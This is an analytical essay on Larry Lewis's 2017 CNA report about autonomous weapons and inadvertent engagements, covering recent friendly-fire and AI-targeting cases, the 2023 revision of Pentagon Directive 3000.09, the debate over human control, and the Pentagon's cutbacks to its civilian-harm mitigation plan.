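In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and in March 2026 there were reports that friendly fire had brought down US F-15Es over Kuwait. On these facts, the two cases show that friendly fire still happens, but not which of the failures Lewis expected occurred, or whether automation or poor data links played any part. Both cases look like the shootdowns of 2003, and the Gettysburg carries Aegis, but those similarities don't establish a cause. The software may have misclassified an aircraft, the aircraft's IFF equipment may have failed, or someone may have misread a correct display. For the Tornado shot down in 2003, it took a full inquiry with the aircraft's data recorder to separate these possibilities.

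Crootof writes that a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, early in 2026 killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls, and that it appears to have been a US strike. Some people suspected that Claude Gov, Anthropic's AI model for defence use, was partly to blame. When Crootof wrote in April, an investigation was under way and nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. She thinks the likely cause was insufficient or inappropriate data used to select targets.

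If she is right, this was a misidentification of the kind Lewis expected. But it would not show that AI makes such errors more likely, because US forces had made similar ones before. Crootof compares it with two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. She blames both on people who read ambiguous information as confirming what they already believed.

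The best evidence for Lewis's concerns about trust and testing is the pace of the Iran war as a whole. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credits AI tools with producing roughly 1,000 targets a day. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. In Gaza, some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to check a target. Shoker and Dorsey argue that AI companies' tests, which are run in controlled conditions, show little about whether a tired officer with seconds to decide will question a model's output.

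This is evidence of dangerous conditions, but Shoker and Dorsey do not trace any particular death to them. They cite a count by the monitoring group Airwars of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, but it does not show how many died in strikes that relied on AI.

Lewis had partly anticipated this. In August 2018 he complained that AI targeting tools, which the military was already using, were getting less attention than autonomous weapons. But he expected errors to go uncorrected mainly because a weapon would be out of contact with people. In Iran and Gaza, people were still approving the targets, and the danger was that they had too little time to check them.

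## What does the report recommend, and did the Pentagon act on it?

Lewis wanted the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons, and to make fewer mistakes with them than it had with earlier weapons. In its summary of the 2017 report, CNA groups his proposals under four recommendations.

### The four recommendations

Lewis wants the Pentagon to become a "fast follower" of commercial AI. Companies would do most of the inventing, and the military would spot useful work early and adopt it soon afterwards. The military needs its own technical experts and clear priorities for its research money to do this. It should also track what rival powers are developing and learn from new systems as it uses them. The approach depends on companies' willingness to help. In October 2018 Lewis pointed to the controversy over Google's work on Project Maven as a sign that the United States might find it harder to get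 that help than China or Russia.

He also wants the Pentagon to put interoperability first when it develops autonomous systems. Under his recommendations, programme managers would treat it as a continuing concern, and policy would require it. The military would test connections in live events and support its experiments with data and analysis.

The third recommendation is to secure "freedom of action", meaning the political and military room to use autonomy at all. Lewis proposes a study of the overall risks of lethal autonomy, extensive training for operators and commanders on the systems, and a new approach to testing. He also recommends an export policy for autonomy and early work on issues that might cause friction with allies. He wants the Pentagon to talk seriously with Congress, civil society groups and other governments, and to study why the Second Offset succeeded.

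Finally, Lewis recommends ways to help autonomous weapons avoid inadvertent engagements. He says the military should monitor for misidentifications, build in robust identification friend or foe (IFF), use all available information to keep friendly forces out of danger, and take civilian casualties into account. It should also develop criteria for the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some weapons. In his March 2018 paper for CNA, Lewis cites the 2017 report for more specific habits, such as waiting when time allows and checking for civilians nobody had noticed earlier.

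Only this last recommendation is mainly about safety, though some of the others serve both safety and military effectiveness. Training, for example, should reduce mistakes and make commanders more willing to use the weapons. CNA's abstract presents military effectiveness and American principles as compatible, but they can conflict in practice. A department that adopts commercial technology within months has less time for the new kind of testing Lewis also wants.

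### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapon uses force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice unless an exemption applies. The first approval, before formal development, comes from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official. The first group checks, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further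 input from an operator. A weapon out of radio contact can't get that input, so it must stop.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, do not need this review. Nor do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, his notes on the new text, Scharre (2023) gives aircraft as an example of a permitted target. A Patriot defending a base in automatic mode would therefore probably be exempt, even though the Patriot shootdowns are among Lewis's main examples of what can go wrong. The directive's rules on testing and training would still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

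The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This definition may be narrower than Lewis's "inadvertent engagements". In Kunar in 2011, the US commander intended to attack the people on the ridge but was wrong about who they were. Lewis's term clearly covers that mistake, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether the directive's definition does.

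### What changed in 2023

The Pentagon said the core of the directive was the same as before, according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and called the new text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The text grew from 15 pages to 24, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits. Much of the extra length explains the review procedure: a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs review, a working group to advise on it, and a rule that officials must document their reasons when they decide a weapon does not need review. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, says the old text did not make clear how to start a review or whom to ask about one.

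He also identifies substantive changes, some of which made the policy stricter. The new directive limits where a weapon can operate, as well as how long, which the old one already limited. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or intended setting change substantially. Reviewers must now consider the risk to anyone or anything other than the target. Before the military fields a weapon, they must also confirm that someone will monitor it for new causes of failure and that engineers can reprogram it quickly.

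Other changes loosened the rules. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, but now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. Supervised defensive weapons no longer need people beside them who could shut them down by hand. The senior officials used to have to request a waiver together, but now any one of them can request it.

CNA's summary does not specify what Lewis's review criteria should contain, but his other proposals give a rough standard for comparison.

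| What Lewis asked for in 2017 | What the 2023 directive contains |
|---|---|
| Criteria for senior review | Seven conditions before development and seven before fielding |
| Monitoring for misidentifications | Monitoring for changes that could cause failures, but no duty to count misidentifications |
| Robust IFF, and use of available information to protect friendly forces | No specific condition |
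| Attention to civilian casualties | The design and planned use must account for risks to non-targets, and lawyers must review the weapon |
| A new approach to testing | Tests against an adapting enemy and for unexpected behaviour, with further tests after changes |
| Training for operators and commanders | The services must certify operators' training and review it periodically |
| Policy requirements on interoperability | No specific condition |
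| An export policy for autonomy | Sales follow existing rules |

The directive comes closest to Lewis's recommendations on testing, training and monitoring. Its gaps on IFF and interoperability are more surprising, because those problems contributed to the 2003 shootdowns. Reviewers could raise both under "risks to non-targets", but they don't have to. The Pentagon kept its earlier rule on exports, since the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as amended in 2017, also sent foreign sales through the existing procedures.

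It is hard to know how strictly officials apply any of this. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons.

It is also uncertain whether the 2023 text still applied unchanged at the end of 2026. In July 2026, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's definitions, on which there was still no agreement. That suggests the Pentagon had not yet settled them with a new directive.

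### The argument over human control

Lewis wrote the March 2018 paper for the governments taking part in the UN talks, and in April he spoke to their representatives, according to his CNA biography.

Lewis wants governments to judge autonomous weapons by how often they cause inadvertent engagements, and to worry less about whether a person pulls the trigger. He compares these weapons to the self-driving cars in an early study, which were five times more likely than ordinary cars to be in a crash but were never at fault. Similarly, he argues, a weapon could comply with the law of war and still cause deaths that better precautions would have prevented.

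One of those precautions is to spread human control over the whole targeting process. The International Committee of the Red Cross had already described control at three stages: when engineers develop and test a weapon, when someone activates it, and when it selects and attacks targets. Lewis adds planning and coordination, which US military doctrine already counts as part of control. His evidence is the fall in civilian casualties in Afghanistan after 2009. He thinks a key reason was that commanders moved some of the work to earlier stages, which left soldiers with fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment.

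The paper recommends using autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as underwater or in air defence, and moving to harder settings only after learning from the easier ones. Lewis admits that air defence still carries a risk of friendly fire. He also suggests that if autonomous weapons prove less likely than other weapons to hit the wrong people, the law of war might require states to use them. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons.

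Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts reached a very different conclusion in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), which also draws on air-defence incidents, including the Patriot shootdowns. They argue that decades of automation have gradually moved operators from controlling weapons to supervising them. Operators often don't understand how the system reaches its results, know too little about the situation to question them, and have too little time to think. A person may still formally approve an attack or be able to stop it, but this role has lost much of its meaning.

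Both sides agree that human control guarantees very little. Lewis's best argument is that even full control over the final decision fails when the person has the wrong information. In Kunar, people made the decision and the soldiers still mistook girls cutting grass for fighters, so requiring a human to approve every attack would not have prevented the mistake.

Bode and Watts have the better argument about what happens once a system is running. Planners cannot foresee every situation, so someone has to be able to recognise an error and stop the attack. If governments count planning and testing as human control, they can claim to have it even when nobody can recognise an error and intervene.

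The evidence from Afghanistan supports adding earlier controls, but it does not settle the dispute in Lewis's favour. After the reforms, soldiers and pilots still decided whether to fire, so the evidence gives little indication of whether earlier controls can replace that decision. Governments can learn a weapon's true rate of inadvertent engagements, the measure Lewis proposes, only by using it in war, so they need another standard for deciding whether to field it. One standard they can test in advance is the operator's ability to understand and stop the weapon.

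### Did the report influence policy?

There is little evidence that the Pentagon acted on the report, though Lewis's colleagues at CNA used it. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, a later CNA brief, cites it for ways to ensure that autonomous weapons behave as intended, and recommends that the US military start with ship defence and underwater operations.

Lewis's Pentagon studies and his place on the US delegation to the UN talks gave him better access to officials than most outside analysts had. But the American position at those talks predated his report. Both the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the aim of preventing unintended engagements come from the 2012 directive, to which the 2017 amendment made only administrative changes.

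The 2023 directive matches Lewis's report on several points, but there are explanations other than his influence. The Pentagon said it was responding to new technology, a changed security environment and its own reorganisation. Scharre traces many of the additions to the rise of deep learning, the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI and confusion about the review process. Lewis was dissatisfied with the early response, writing in December 2019 that the Pentagon had "done little to act on promises" to address the safety risks of AI.

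There is better evidence that Lewis's earlier work on civilian casualties influenced the Pentagon. In August 2022 the Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The DoD Inspector General (2026) cites congressional auditors who identified nine studies, published between April 2013 and March 2022, as fundamental to the plan. CNA published none of them, so the 2017 report was not among the nine. But the Joint Staff published at least one, and Lewis wrote a study of civilian casualties for its lessons-learned office in April 2013. That study was probably one of the nine, since its date and publisher both fit, though the Inspector General does not list them by title.

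### What happened to the 2022 plan

The plan would have put several of Lewis's ideas into practice for all weapons, autonomous or not. It called for "red teams", independent groups that challenge a plan's assumptions, partly to avoid misidentifying targets. The Pentagon also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required by law, and began building a shared database of incidents. The database could have helped the military monitor for misidentifications, as Lewis recommended in 2017.

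The Inspector General reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. But it had not fully achieved any of them by the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025. This was partly because departments struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide which office was responsible for each action until December 2024.

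In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed closing the centre or cutting it sharply. The Army also proposed scrapping the whole plan. In May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre. The Defense Secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The steering committee no longer met, the Army had ended funding for the database, and the centre had lost many of its staff and leaders. One military command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025.

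The Inspector General warned that the Pentagon might be failing to comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the commands said the cuts raised the risk to civilians and to the mission, and that attacks on misidentified targets also waste munitions. In its formal response, however, the Joint Staff disputed several of the findings and maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties. The Inspector General said the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence. The policy chief rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan to comply with the law.

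Meanwhile, the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI and autonomy, including the AI targeting tools it relied on in the war with Iran. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, the command's planners received near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

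Lewis recommended fast adoption together with stronger safeguards. The Inspector General evaluated the civilian-harm plan, not AI targeting, so the findings do not link the cuts to any particular strike. But independent checks on identification become more important when software proposes targets faster than people can examine them, and the Army has stopped paying the instructors who trained its red teams.
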